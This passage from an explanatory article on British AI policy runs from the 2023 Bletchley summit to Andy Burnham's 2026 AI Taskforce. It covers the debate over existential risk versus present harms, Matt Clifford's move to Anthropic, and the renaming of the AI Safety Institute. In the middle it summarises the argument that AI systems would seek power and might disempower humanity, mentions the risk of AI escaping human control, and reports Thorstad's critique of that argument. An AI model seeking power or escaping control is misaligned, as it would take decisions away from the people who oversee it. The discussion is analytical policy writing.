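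In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit, compared fears about AI with earlier fears about cyber attacks. Governments had worried in good faith about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data on an industrial scale. Martin feared that hype about extinction could have the same effect. The comparison is a good warning, though it assumes that the new threat is as remote as the old one proved to be.

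Erich Grunewald took the opposite view in a December 2023 essay, "Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI". Philosophers and AI researchers have cited it in *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The British case gives Grunewald some support, because Sunak's government asked its new institute to study bias and the manipulation of public opinion as well as extinction risk.

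### Was the concern justified?

Whether Sunak's priorities were harmful also depends on how serious the risk is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes one of the main arguments for taking it seriously. According to that argument, power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek it and might end up taking it from humanity. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that the rest follows. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals too, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because other things matter as well. To conclude that catastrophe would follow, proponents have to show that AI systems would care so little about people that they would disempower all of them.

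Thorstad thinks the usual arguments fail to show this. In one informal test, Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood the problem with a badly specified goal, but weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act if nobody had asked it the question.

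Even if Thorstad is right about the argument, a government that doubts AI will destroy humanity can still want to know what the most powerful models can do. Sunak made roughly this case before the summit, when only the companies that built such models were testing them. Most of what the summit produced addressed that problem. Gill lists an agreement that developers would submit models for governments to test, a permanent AI Safety Institute in Britain, an international scientific report, and further summits in other countries. Gill judged this to be near the upper end of what anyone could have expected two weeks earlier.

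Martin agreed that the summit had been worthwhile, partly because the alternative was no meeting at all. Twenty-eight governments, including China's, supported the Bletchley Declaration, but both it and the agreement with the companies were thin on detail and not legally binding. The results lasted longer than that might suggest. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, describes the scientific report that 100 experts completed in 2025 and the seven other countries that set up institutes like Britain's. It is therefore hard to argue that the summit was only a show for technology executives, although Sunak's deferential interview with Elon Musk afterwards did a lot to encourage that criticism.

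### From the Safety Institute to the AI Taskforce

In November 2024 Hassabis addressed the cabinet of Keir Starmer, Sunak's Labour successor. He had briefed Sunak on the existential threat from AI, but now he presented AI as a solution to the government's problems. The New Statesman dates the government's commitment to AI to that meeting. Hassabis had kept his access after the change of party, though the government's main interest in AI had shifted from danger to growth.

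The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that it would no longer look at societal risks such as bias, and would have a new team on criminal misuse. Hogarth, its chair, insisted that it had concentrated on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, replied that the government had promised to deal with the wider harms through the institute, and that it was unclear who would do so now. Meyer also thought, wrongly, that the institute had stopped focusing on the danger of AI escaping human control; it continued to work on this under the new name.

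The change fits poorly with the theory that concern about existential risk had displaced attention to present harms. Ministers were trying to move away from what Feryal Clark, Labour's AI minister, called "doomsday scenarios", yet they cut the work on bias. In UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering* (2025), Clark complained that Sunak's government had turned the public against a useful technology. AI Now had criticised the same policy as helpful to the industry.

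In 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic, where Sunak was already working, as managing director of international affairs. Tom Darling, who runs a campaign for a fairer transition to AI, attacked the move in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. Darling argued that Clifford had been the public face of a strategy to build up British AI companies and would now use the contacts from that job on behalf of an American competitor. Clifford at first planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency with £800 million to spend on ambitious research, and to stand aside only from matters involving Anthropic. After a backlash he agreed to leave, but would stay for six months as interim chair. He said that nobody had asked him to resign, and that he was leaving to keep the new job from becoming a distraction.

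The move does not show that Clifford's advice in 2023 was biased towards Anthropic. Proving that would require a decision that favoured the company, or evidence that Clifford already had such a job in mind. Darling's proposal for a compulsory waiting period does not depend on either, because it is meant to spare the public from having to guess at an adviser's motives. The six months at ARIA are a good argument for it, since they give an Anthropic executive access to confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy.

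On 24 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, set up another AI Taskforce. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, the former science minister who had introduced Hassabis to Starmer's cabinet. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the taskforce's job is to transform public services and increase growth, whereas Sunak's taskforce had ended up working on safety. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute moved to the central office that houses the new taskforce. This could help the institute's warnings reach the prime minister faster, or make them easier to overrule, because the people who test AI for danger now work alongside those in charge of spreading it through the public sector.
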